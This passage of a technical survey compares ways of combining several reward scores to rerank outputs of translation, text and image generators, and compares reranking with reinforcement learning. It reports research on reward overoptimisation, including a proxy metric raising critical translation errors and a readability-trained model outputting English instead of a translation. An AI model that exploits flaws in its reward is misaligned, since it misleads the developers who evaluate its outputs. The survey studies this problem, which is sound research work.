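$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \log \sigma\big(r_j(x, y) - r_j^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $r_j^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference score for reward $j$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability that a person prefers the output to the reference on that quality. If the judgements on different qualities are independent for a given output, the product of these probabilities is the chance that the output beats the reference on all of them. The logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing the winner.

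Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two outputs. One beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both qualities, and the other with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The sums of their raw rewards are equal, because

$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} + \log\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \log\frac{0.45}{0.55} + \log\frac{0.99}{0.01} = 4.39$$

The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum ranks the balanced output higher. In the wasp example, where the scores are already probabilities, it selects the plan with warnings.

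The references determine how strictly the rule requires every quality. Let $z_j$ be a candidate's margin over the reference on reward $j$. If the candidates are far below their references, $\log \sigma(z_j)$ is close to $z_j$ and the rule behaves like an ordinary sum. If they are far above, $\log \sigma(z_j)$ is close to $-e^{-z_j}$, so the smallest margin dominates and the rule behaves more like the maximin rule. A lower reference also makes a reward's term level off sooner, so the other rewards influence the choice more. The references therefore play the role of weights, and developers still have to choose them.

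The independence assumption can fail as well. If a single factual error makes an answer both unhelpful and harmful, multiplying the two probabilities counts that error twice.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on lists of up to 191 answers, using the median score of ordinary samples as the reference for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a larger reward model to check whether each selected answer beat the median on both. The transformed sum selected such answers more often than the best of nine weighted sums. The test somewhat favors the transformed sum because it measures what that rule maximizes. A user who would accept slightly less helpfulness for much more harmlessness might prefer some of the answers counted as failures.

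DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow used a closely related formula earlier. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), it generated eight replies, four without a web search and four based on search results, and returned the one with the highest

$$\sigma\big(r_{\text{pref}} - \bar{r}_{\text{pref}}\big) \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $r_{\text{pref}}$ is a score learned from human preferences, $\bar{r}_{\text{pref}}$ is its average on validation data, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the dialogue follows rule $i$. Taking logarithms gives a log-sigmoid term for preference plus the average of $\log p_i$ over the rules.

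That average weakens the effect of each rule. With 20 rules, a reply that has only a 10% chance of following one rule and certainly follows the other 19 gets a rule factor of $0.1^{1/20} = 0.89$. If its preference factor were 0.95, it would beat a reply that certainly follows all 20 rules but has a preference factor of 0.80. Without the root, the first reply's rule factor would be 0.1.

Sparrow also used the same reference score for every dialogue, so a prompt's arbitrary constant could change the balance between preference and rules. Its developers reduced this effect by training the preference model to give negative scores when raters marked all the replies to a prompt as poor.

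In the developers' tests, reranking increased the share of evidence-citing replies that raters found plausible and supported, from 57% for the fine-tuned model alone to 76% when it selected from eight candidates. The developers also used the formula to decide whether to show search evidence, and the resulting choices agreed with raters about 90% of the time. These results don't show whether the product works better than other ways of combining the same scores.

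### Averaging ranks

Rank averaging avoids the problem of scale by keeping only each reward's order. If $\text{rank}_j(y)$ is 1 for the best candidate on reward $j$, the rule is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \text{rank}_j(y)$$

If candidates are compared by their average rank across the rewards, adding a constant to a reward or changing its units has no effect, and one very large score can't dominate. In the wasp example, the plan with warnings wins with an average rank of 2.5.

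This rule is popular for image generators, whose scorers use very different scales. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) combined three of them: an aesthetic score, CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, and ImageReward, a model of general human preference. The same generator produced images for two benchmarks. On DrawBench, a language model graded images from 0 to 100, while T2I-CompBench checks whether details such as shapes and textures match the prompt:

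| Selection by | DrawBench grade | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 84.29 | 0.519 | 0.629 |
| Aesthetic score | 86.04 | 0.512 | 0.583 |
| CLIPScore | 86.15 | 0.572 | 0.701 |
| ImageReward | 87.09 | 0.627 | 0.736 |
| Average rank of all three | 88.18 | 0.596 | 0.720 |

Averaging the ranks worked best on DrawBench, which tests many aspects of an image. On T2I-CompBench, ImageReward alone did better than the averaged ranks in all six categories, because the aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt but still made up a third of each average. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) and *Tuning Real-World Image Restoration at Inference* (2026) also average the ranks from the same three scorers.

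Rank averaging still lets a high score make up for a low one. The full plan comes first on helpfulness and last on safety, so it has the same average rank as the brief advice. Moving up one place also counts the same whether the score gap is 0.01 or 0.5.

Losing candidates can also decide the result. Without the vague plan, the other four answers would tie with an average rank of 2.5. Such a tie occurs with any two rewards if every candidate is Pareto-optimal and no two candidates have equal scores on either reward, because the order on one reward is then the reverse of the order on the other. The plan with warnings wins only because the vague plan ranks below it on both rewards but above each of the other three answers on one.

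### Pareto sorting

Pareto sorting avoids weights and common scales by comparing candidates on each reward separately. The system puts all Pareto-optimal candidates into a first front, removes them, and repeats the process on the rest to form later fronts. In the wasp example, the first front contains every answer except the vague plan, including the full plan and the refusal.

The first front grows quickly with the number of rewards. With 16 candidates and independent rewards, it contains 3.4 candidates on average for two rewards, 6.5 for three and 11.9 for five. Sorting then removes little, and the user still needs a single output, so the system has to apply another rule:

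- Lee and colleagues chose at random from the front. They used it to select training examples for image generators, from 16 images per prompt, and took the bad examples from the opposite front. With their training method and the SDXL generator, the trained model beat the original on an aesthetic score for 79.2% of prompts, compared with 75.0% when they selected examples by the sum of the rewards. On a general preference score, both methods reached 61.2%. A random choice suits training data better than a live system, where it could return the full plan or the refusal.
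- *optimize_anything* (2026), a system for improving prompts and other text, chooses a candidate with a probability proportional to the number of objectives on which it is the best. With many objectives, this favors broadly good candidates. With only helpfulness and safety, it would choose the full plan half the time and the refusal otherwise.
- Levy, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models*, repeatedly pass through one shared search tree of partly generated crystals and draw new weights at random for each pass, so that a single search finds materials with different trade-offs. Combining random weights with an argmax would return the full plan 58% of the time, the refusal 36% and the plan with warnings 6%, if every weight were equally likely. It would never return the brief advice.
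- *CRAFT* (2026), which searches for prompts that are both accurate and cheap, keeps several candidates. When a front is too large, it starts with the two extremes and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from those already chosen.

Keeping a varied set is useful when a person will choose from it or a search will continue from it. For a single automatic choice, the final rule matters more than the sorting. If that rule picks the highest weighted sum and all the weights are positive, sorting beforehand doesn't change the result, because the candidate with the highest sum is always in the first front.

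### When a weighted sum is still the right choice

A weighted sum is appropriate when a gain in one quality can make up for a loss in another at a roughly constant rate. Noisy-channel reranking is an example, since Bayes' rule adds the log-probabilities. A sum may also suit a publisher who would accept a slightly stiffer sentence for a more accurate one, as long as none of the likely candidates is unacceptable.

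A weighted sum is also a good default for reward models trained on comparisons. The arbitrary constants in their scores don't affect which candidate has the highest weighted sum, but they can change the winner under a fixed threshold, the maximin rule or a log-sigmoid with a fixed reference. A weighted sum also suits several rewards that measure the same quality, because it averages out their independent errors.

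Many tasks combine strict requirements with qualities that can trade off, and LaMDA handles both by filtering for safety and then ranking by a weighted sum. Developers can test whether such a filter is worthwhile by picking winners from stored, scored candidates with and without it. If the filter rarely changes the winner, it has little effect on quality. If it often does, people can judge the two winners in those cases to see whether the filter removes bad outputs or good ones.

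## Experiments with one reward and with several

Combining rewards takes extra computation, and fitting the weights takes a validation set. Two translation experiments come closest to showing whether combining rewards improves the outputs enough to justify this extra work, because both used a weighted sum of learned rewards for reranking and had human ratings of the outputs.

### A comparison of four rankers

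In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes and colleagues tested reranking on four translation tasks. For English to German and English to Russian, they used large models from the winning entries in a 2019 competition, trained on over 20 million sentence pairs. For English to French and a second English-to-German task, they trained small models on a little over 200,000 pairs. The baseline was beam search, keeping five partial translations at each step. They compared it with four ways of choosing from a list of candidates:

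- Fixed reranking returned the candidate with the highest score from COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference.
- Tuned reranking used a weighted sum of COMET-QE, three other quality-estimation metrics and the generator's log-probability, with weights fitted to maximise COMET on a validation set.
- Minimum Bayes risk decoding returned the candidate most similar to the others according to COMET.
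- A two-stage ranker shortened the list by tuned reranking, then applied minimum Bayes risk decoding to the rest.

The two rerankers had 200 candidates to choose from. Minimum Bayes risk decoding had only 50, because it compares every pair.

Professional translators rated 300 sentences per task from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (a perfect translation). They saw all the versions of a sentence side by side, in random order. An asterisk marks a rating significantly higher than that of beam search:

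| Task | Beam search | COMET-QE alone | Tuned sum | Minimum Bayes risk | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 4.30 |
| English–Russian, large model | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 | 3.66 | 3.72* |
| English–German, small model | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90* | 3.79* | 3.83* |
| English–French, small model | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05* | 4.05* | 4.09* |

Reranking with COMET-QE alone got the lowest human rating on every task, though with the small English-to-German model it was nearly tied with beam search. Yet it scored higher than beam search on COMET every time. For English to Russian, COMET rose from 0.536 to 0.621, which would look like a large improvement on its own, but the human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25.

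The tuned sum got a higher rating than COMET-QE alone on all four tasks, and it was significantly better than beam search with both small models. For English to French, its rating of 4.05 was slightly above the 4.00 for the human reference translations. With the large models, its lead over beam search was small enough to be due to chance.

A more detailed evaluation did find a difference for English to Russian. Experts marked each error in the large models' translations as minor, major or critical, with penalties of 1, 5 and 10 points. In the resulting score, higher is better:

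| English–Russian | Minor | Major | Critical | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 17 | 239 | 49 | 79.78 |
| COMET-QE alone | 13 | 254 | 80 | 76.25 |
| Tuned sum | 9 | 141 | 45 | 85.97* |
| Minimum Bayes risk | 8 | 182 | 40 | 83.65 |
| Two-stage | 11 | 134 | 45 | 86.78* |

The translations that COMET-QE selected had 63% more critical errors than those from beam search. The translations that the tuned sum selected had about as many critical errors as those from beam search, but 41% fewer major errors and about half as many wrong word choices. For English to German, the tuned sum had the highest score of the five systems, 96.20 against 95.66 for beam search, but that difference was not significant.

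### What else the tuned sum changed

The tuned sum used more metrics than the fixed reranker, but it also included the generator's log-probability, and its weights came from a search that used human references. Any of these could explain why it did better, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using several rewards.

The log-probability term may explain a good part of the gain. If COMET-QE overrates some strange translations, the generator will often have given them a low probability, so this term lowers their total score. A sum of only COMET-QE and the log-probability might have avoided many of the critical errors without the other three metrics, but Fernandes and colleagues don't report testing this.

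They did test each of the four quality-estimation metrics alone, though only with automatic scores. BLEURT is the most informative of these scores here, because none of the rankers in the following table used it for selecting or tuning:

| Task | Beam search | Best single metric | Tuned sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 0.738 | 0.746 | 0.755 |
| English–Russian, large model | 0.695 | 0.713 | 0.724 |
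| English–German, small model | 0.664 | 0.685 | 0.712 |
| English–French, small model | 0.653 | 0.668 | 0.702 |

The tuned sum beat the best single metric on every task, even though that metric had the advantage of being chosen after the results were known. The best metric was COMET-QE on three tasks and TransQuest on the fourth, so a developer could not have relied on the same one everywhere. The tuned sum's BLEURT scores may be too high, however, because its weights were chosen to maximise COMET, and BLEURT and COMET were trained on similar human ratings.

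Reranking by a single reward can work, despite the poor results for COMET-QE. When Tan and colleagues selected by a newer metric, CometKiwi, human ratings rose with all five of their generators. The two results are hard to compare, because they measured the improvement over a single random sample, which is usually easier to beat than beam search.

### Four rewards trained on ChatGPT's ratings

Wang and colleagues, who had ChatGPT label the training data for their reward models, ran the other experiment. For translation, they trained separate models to score accuracy, completeness, fluency and style. The generator produced 50 candidates per sentence by top-k sampling, and the system returned the one with the highest weighted sum. They fitted the weights to a reference-based metric on a validation set, as in the earlier experiment. The table compares beam search with reranking by the larger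 of their two sizes of reward model:

| Measure | Beam search | Four rewards |
|---|---|---|
| German–English, BLEU | 34.57 | 28.90 |
| German–English, COMET-20 | 37.07 | 44.37 |
| German–English, human rating | 3.755 | 3.930 |
| English–German, BLEU | 27.26 | 20.72 |
| English–German, COMET-20 | 49.79 | 51.74 |

The human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, cover 200 German sentences of 3 to 25 tokens. Like the COMET-20 scores (from the 2020 version of COMET), they indicate that reranking helped, despite the large fall in BLEU. Some of that fall may come from sampling, because sampled translations usually match the reference less closely than beam search output, even before reranking. The BLEU score of a single random sample would show how much.

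Larger reward models clearly improved the results. With the smaller models, the same four rewards raised COMET-20 for German to English only to 40.37 and the human rating to 3.873. The larger models added another 4.0 points of COMET-20, more than the 3.3 points that the smaller models had gained over beam search.

The experiment lacks a direct comparison with one reward. Wang and colleagues had a suitable single model, which scores meaning and grammar together, but they used it to rerank only the outputs of a generator already trained on that reward by reinforcement learning. That system got a human rating of 3.916 and a COMET-20 score of 44.53, while the four rewards with the original generator got 3.930 and 44.37. A comparison that isolates the effect of the number of rewards would use the single model and the four-reward sum to rerank the same lists from the original generator, with human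 ratings of both sets of winners. Testing each of the four rewards alone would also show whether one of them, perhaps accuracy, accounts for most of the gain.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the system with one reward had overfitted to it. That may be right, but a gap of 0.014 on 200 sentences is too small to support any explanation. A one-point change in the scores of only about three sentences would produce it.

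They also reranked summaries of news articles, with rewards for coherence, consistency, relevance and fluency. ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference, fell from 17.85 to 15.88. ChatGPT's rating rose from 72.29 to 75.65 when it was given the reference summary, but only from 73.68 to 74.01 when it was not. ChatGPT's ratings also improved on a third task, rewriting informal sentences in a formal style. These ratings are weak evidence, because the reward models were trained on ChatGPT's judgements. If ChatGPT overrates some kind of summary, the reward models will probably select that kind, and ChatGPT will then rate it highly. The human evaluation covered only translation.

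### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference. It arises when developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. The interference is direct if the metric selects the outputs, as in reranking, and indirect if it influences the generator's parameters, for example by filtering the training data.

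The normal model of a noisy reward shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the selection metric and the evaluation metric both equal the true quality plus an error. The true quality has variance $\sigma_q^2$, both errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$, and $c$ is the correlation between the two errors. The covariance of the two metrics is then $\sigma_q^2 + c\,\sigma_e^2$, so selecting the best of $N$ raises the evaluation metric by

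$$m_N\, \frac{\sigma_q^2 + c\,\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

With 16 candidates and both variances equal to 1, the true gain is 1.25. The evaluation metric would report:

| Correlation between the errors | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 |
| 1 (same metric) | 2.50 |

Reranking and evaluating with the same metric makes the gain look twice as large as it is here. Evaluating with a different metric still exaggerates the gain by half if the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Only the correlation between the errors causes this exaggeration, and it is hard to measure because good metrics also agree with each other when their errors are unrelated.

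Pombal and colleagues measured the effect with a translation model of 7 billion parameters. They drew 20 candidates per sentence and selected by minimum Bayes risk decoding, with a different metric as the similarity score each time. For English to Chinese, the results were:

| Selection by | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy output) | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
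| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

COMET and BLEURT scores were each highest when the same metric was used to select the translations. When COMET is not also used for selection, a gain of more than one COMET point normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. That conclusion would be unsafe here, because BLEU and BLEURT both fell when COMET was used for selection.

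The effect is clearer for individual sentences. As a baseline without interference, Pombal and colleagues compared the greedy outputs of a 70-billion-parameter model with those of the 7-billion-parameter one. COMET and chrF, which counts shared character sequences, moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from selecting by COMET, that share was about 63%, and for roughly another third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Sentences with no change in chrF still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Selecting by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less strongly, and the same distortion appeared when they compared COMET with human ratings. Evaluating with a different neural metric therefore reduces interference but does not remove it.

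Metrics that count matching words, such as BLEU, can understate the gains from reranking. They penalize good translations that use different words from the reference, and selection may favor such translations. In the experiments of Fernandes and of Wang, BLEU fell in several cases where human ratings rose. A rise in COMET or a fall in BLEU may therefore be misleading.

### Correcting an inflated score

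Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It estimates the score that the interfering metric would have given if it had not influenced the system:

1. Collect translations from systems that did not use the interfering metric, such as the same generator with greedy decoding.
2. Score them with the interfering metric and several other metrics.
3. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the interfering metric's score from the others.
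4. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted score in place of the inflated one.

They tested it on a 2024 translation competition in which one system had used COMET to choose its outputs. Automatic metrics ranked that system first for all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not. The test measured how well each metric agreed with people about pairs of systems that included the affected one, and whether it was confident in the same cases. An agreement of 1 would be perfect:

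| Metric | All pairs | Pairs of high-quality systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, corrected | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made almost no difference over all pairs and helped only slightly with the best systems. Replacing COMET with either of the other metrics made the agreement a little worse, so avoiding the selection metric did not help in this case. Pombal and colleagues got a better result, 0.8656 over all pairs, by training on every unaffected system and using only metrics that need references. But they found this version by comparing variants on the same competition data, and the test involved only one affected system.

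The correction can't fully succeed if the other metrics share COMET's errors, because the scores it starts from are then inflated too. Human ratings remain the safest basis for saying that reranking improved quality, but many studies lack them. For example, *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* lists the absence of human evaluation among its limitations and notes that it would have helped to measure overfitting.

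### Ensembles of translation metrics

Combining metrics can reduce the problem, since a translation that one metric overrates may get an ordinary score from the others. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this with lists of 128 candidates. They first selected translations with one metric at a time and compared the automatic scores with human ratings. Neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations selected with the same metric and of those selected with other neural metrics.

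They then ranked the candidates separately by each metric in an ensemble and returned the one with the best average rank. In their human evaluation, ensembles did better than a single metric. This result is more direct evidence for combining rewards than the two experiments with weighted sums, because changing the metrics didn't require changing the generator.

This comparison still does not test a weighted sum, because averaging ranks gives each metric the same influence, whereas fitted weights can give more reliable metrics more influence. Most of the single-metric systems also used minimum Bayes risk decoding, so the results are weaker evidence about the plain argmax of a quality-estimation score. Because only one person rated each translation, a difference between two systems may partly reflect how strict the raters were.

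A large ensemble also makes evaluation harder. If a developer has six good metrics and uses all six to select outputs, none of them can serve as an independent check. Keeping one out of the ensemble helps only if its errors differ from those of the other five.

### One reward model against several judges

For general-purpose language models, recent results show that one good reward model can match or beat a combination. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares a single 8-billion-parameter reward model with an ensemble of all the large language models that helped label its training data. On seven benchmarks with known correct choices, the reward model averaged 88.6 and the ensemble 86.0. Its advantage was clearest on benchmarks of subjective preferences, resistance to superficial style, and best-of-N selection.

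The comparison doesn't show that fewer rewards are better. The reward model had learned from the ensemble's judgements under human guidance, while the ensemble relied on prompts and combined repeated answers. To limit costs, some members also gave fewer answers than others. But the result does suggest training one reward model on the verdicts of several judges, which would cost less than running all of them on every candidate.

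*OSReward* (2026) evaluates language models as judges of agents that operate a computer. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, at several times the cost. The gain was small because the judges tended to fail on the same difficult cases. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time.

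The same paper reports that at least one of the judges was right in 99% of cases. This may be weak evidence that a better way of combining them would gain much, because if a verdict is simply pass or fail, at least one of seven coin tosses will also match the correct verdict in 99% of cases. It would be more useful to know whether anything about a case reveals which judge to trust.

Adding a very different reward can help more than adding a similar one. Tan and colleagues reproduced a translation training method whose reward is either a large CometKiwi model alone or CometKiwi with BLEU. With a 3-billion-parameter generator, adding BLEU to the reward raised the test BLEU score from 22.9 to 34.3. It also raised XCOMET, which was not part of the reward, from 69.8 to 72.0. Reranking can't use this combination for new inputs, because BLEU needs a reference translation. The generator's log-probability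 could play a similar role, since it also comes from a very different source than a learned metric.

Changing how a judge scores candidates may also matter more than adding judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* reports that round-robin voting between candidates agreed much better with human judgements than standard quality-aware decoding. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore compare candidates more carefully instead of scoring them with more metrics.

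### What a clean test would need

The evidence supports combining rewards when the best single reward has serious errors that the others don't share. Human raters scored the combination higher in Fernandes's and Kovacs's translation experiments. It is much less clear whether combining rewards works better than using the best one alone when everything else is equal, or how much the fitted weights contribute.

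To find out, a researcher could store one set of candidate lists and apply several selection rules to it. All of them would include the generator's log-probability except the first, a single metric alone, chosen for its results on a validation set. Each of the other rules has a natural comparison:

| Selection rule | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Best metric and log-probability | Best metric alone | The value of the log-probability |
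| All metrics and log-probability, equal influence | Best metric and log-probability | The value of the extra metrics |
| All metrics and log-probability, fitted weights | The same sum with equal influence | The value of fitting the weights |
| Several retrained copies of the best metric, averaged, and log-probability | All metrics and log-probability, equal influence | Whether different metrics help more than copies |

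The rewards have equal influence when each is divided by its typical spread within a list. Without the copies, a gain from averaging out random errors could be mistaken for a gain from measuring different qualities. The experiments should also use lists of different lengths, since a single reward that works well with 16 candidates may fail with 1,000.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* comes fairly close to this design for questions with known answers. It compares Weaver's weighted combination of 33 reward models and judges with the single reward model that scores best on a general benchmark, and with a simple ensemble of the top ten. However, a different single model might do better on the questions being tested. Using known answers avoids interference in evaluation, but translations and summaries don't have them.

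For such open-ended tasks, people should rate the selected outputs without knowing which rule chose them. They only need to rate outputs for inputs where the rules chose differently, because the difference in ratings between the rules is zero for the rest.

The test also has to be large enough. If the difference between two rules' ratings for the same input has a standard deviation of 1 point, a test with 300 inputs has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.16. Such a test would probably detect the fall from 3.62 to 3.25 with COMET-QE, but would probably miss a rise from 3.62 to 3.65. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 780 inputs, and the rise of 0.03 would take about 8,700.

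Shah and Li explain that, to calculate the uncertainty correctly, the researcher should compute one difference per prompt and treat the prompts as the independent observations. Extra candidates or repeated scores for the same prompt make the estimate of that prompt's difference more precise, but they don't count as additional prompts.

If a language model has to replace the human raters, it should not be one of the selection rewards or closely related to one. In the *OSReward* tests, rerunning the same judge changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, so a judge that was also used for selection would need to score each winner again. Rescoring would not remove a consistent bias, however, such as always overrating long answers.

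## Reranking compared with training on the same reward

A developer who has a reward function can also use it to train the generator. Reinforcement learning changes the generator's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable, and each user then gets a single sample. GRPO, a common method for language models, works as follows:

1. Generate a group of outputs for each training prompt and score them.
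2. Subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Adjust the parameters so that outputs with positive results become more probable and the others less probable.
4. Repeat with fresh outputs from the updated generator.

PPO, an older method, compares each score with an estimate from a second network instead of the group's average.

### Where the compute goes

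Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute once, while reranking multiplies the compute for every request. If training takes $H$ GPU-hours, generating an output takes $g$ seconds and scoring it takes $s$ seconds, training uses less compute in total after

$$\frac{3600\,H}{N(g + s) - g}$$

requests. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured these times for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator. An image took 1.75 seconds and scoring it took 0.04, so best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds per prompt. Each 1,000 GPU-hours of training would pay for itself after about 134,000 prompts. The training run that Bhatnagar studied took about 2,000 hours, but a newer method needs so much less that the break-even point would be about 36,000 prompts.

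A popular product passes those numbers quickly. Reranking makes more sense for rare tasks, or while developers are still changing the reward.

### Reward gained and distance moved

Gao and colleagues optimised the same proxy rewards with best-of-N and with PPO, again using a large reward model to supply the true reward. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward under PPO followed

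$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

This curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably doesn't hold for very small $d$.

PPO took far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach its peak and then to decline. Best-of-N's divergence grows only with $\log N$. PPO builds each update on the previous one, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may have come from changes in wording that didn't affect the reward.

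The exact solution of the RLHF objective gains at least as much proxy reward per nat of KL divergence as best-of-N, so these training runs fell well short of what is possible in theory. Most of them had no explicit KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the true reward, so it had about the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

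The two methods look much more alike when the true reward is plotted against the proxy reward. PPO initially needed a larger rise in proxy reward for the same gain in true reward, but it peaked at a higher true reward than best-of-N. A low KL divergence is therefore poor evidence that reranking is safer, and a divergence limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

### Recent comparisons

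Bhatnagar's experiment includes a direct comparison on the same reward. The reward was an automatic check, based on an object detector, of whether an image has the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. The table shows the percentage of images that two other automatic judges both accepted. The training reward can't recognise the objects in some of the prompts, so the first column covers only the 258 prompts whose objects it knows:

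| Generator and selection | Known objects | All 398 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one image | 27.2 | 41.2 |
| Original, best of 16 by the training reward | 43.2 | |
| Original, best of 16 by a vision-language model | 46.0 | 58.8 |
| Original, best of 16 by the judges themselves | 67.0 | 75.6 |
| Trained, one image | 54.6 | 68.0 |
| Trained, best of 16 by a vision-language model | 68.6 | 77.8 |

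One image from the generator trained on the reward was better than the highest-scoring of 16 images from the original generator. Those 16 often included a correct image that did not get the highest score. Training may be less sensitive to such scoring errors because it averages over many scored images, whereas reranking depends on the scores of one short list.

The advantage of training came almost entirely from prompts about position, such as a laptop to the left of a pizza. When people compared the trained generator's image with the image the vision-language model selected from 16, the trained generator was ahead by 37 percentage points on the 79 position prompts. On the other 319 prompts it was 2 points behind, a difference that could be due to chance.

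*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira et al., 2024) reports the opposite result for summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model, used only for evaluation, scored the best of 100 summaries higher than single samples from a PPO-trained generator at every sampling temperature. The PPO run was short, at 10,000 episodes. How reranking compares with reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on how much training the generator gets, as well as on $N$ and the task.

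### Outputs the original generator rarely produces

Best-of-N can make an output at most $N$ times as likely. If a good answer has a probability of one in a billion, best-of-1,000 returns it with a probability of at most one in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update can raise the probability again.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified generator, that $N$ must grow exponentially with output length for best-of-N to match the optimal RLHF solution on very long outputs. At a KL divergence from the original model of 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer (10 nats in total) requires about 60,000 candidates, and a 1,000-token answer requires about 1.3 billion.

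Reinforcement learning still has to sample good outputs before it can reinforce them. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the model has no correct answer to that problem to learn from, though training on other problems may help. Researchers disagree about whether training makes new solutions reachable or mainly makes already reachable ones more frequent. They usually test this with pass@k, the accuracy a perfect reranker would reach with $k$ samples.

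Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured it on 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, with two sizes of Qwen3 model:

| Generator | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| 4 billion, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| 8 billion, original | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
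| 8 billion, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

Training nearly doubled the smaller model's accuracy with one sample, but it gave no advantage with 256 samples. The model's answers also became less varied. Sixteen answers to the same problem had an average of 15.6 different openings before training and 3.2 afterward.

A real reward function will often fail to give the highest score to the one right answer among 256 candidates, so the trained generator can still outperform reranking in practice even where both have the same upper limit on performance.

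Other experiments found that training did extend what a generator could solve. In *KARL* (2026), an agent based on GLM 4.5 Air scored higher after training with its best of two attempts than the original did with its best of 16. That is a large gain, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out the original catching up later, as it did on AIME. Bhatnagar tested up to 128 attempts per prompt and found that the trained image generator solved 20 prompts that the original did not, while the original solved 3 that the trained one did not. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved 10 of those 20.

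The training method also affects the result. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, while applying it directly to the pretrained model raised both. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a different training objective, and its trained model solved three problems that neither the original generator nor a GRPO-trained one solved.

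Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers run the original generator. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), the original generator's pass rates with many samples came close to the trained generator's once both used the same reasoning mode and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Training had shortened the outputs by 25% and reduced the share cut off at the limit from 9.6% to 1.6%. A fair comparison needs a token limit high enough for both generators to finish.

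### Exploiting errors in the reward

Choosing from only $N$ samples also limits how far reranking can exploit a flawed reward. If one output in a million gets an undeservedly high score, best-of-16 returns such an output at most 16 times in a million. Training may sample it once, reinforce it, and make it common. It can also teach the model to exploit the same flaw on other prompts. In the experiment on readable Japanese, a model trained on readability produced an English sentence instead of a translation.

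During training, developers can correct the reward by collecting new judgements on the generator's latest outputs. If a developer splits a total movement $d$ into $k$ equal stages and retrains the reward model before each one, the curve fitted by Gao and colleagues predicts an extra true reward of $\beta d \log k$. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout.

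An automatic judge can also favor the method whose reward it resembles. Bhatnagar compared the automatic judges with human labels. The detector-based judge, which resembled the training reward, accepted 90% of the trained generator's correct images but only 79% of the correct images chosen by reranking. The other judge, a vision-language model like the one used for reranking, accepted 35% of the wrong images chosen by reranking and 19% of the trained generator's wrong images.

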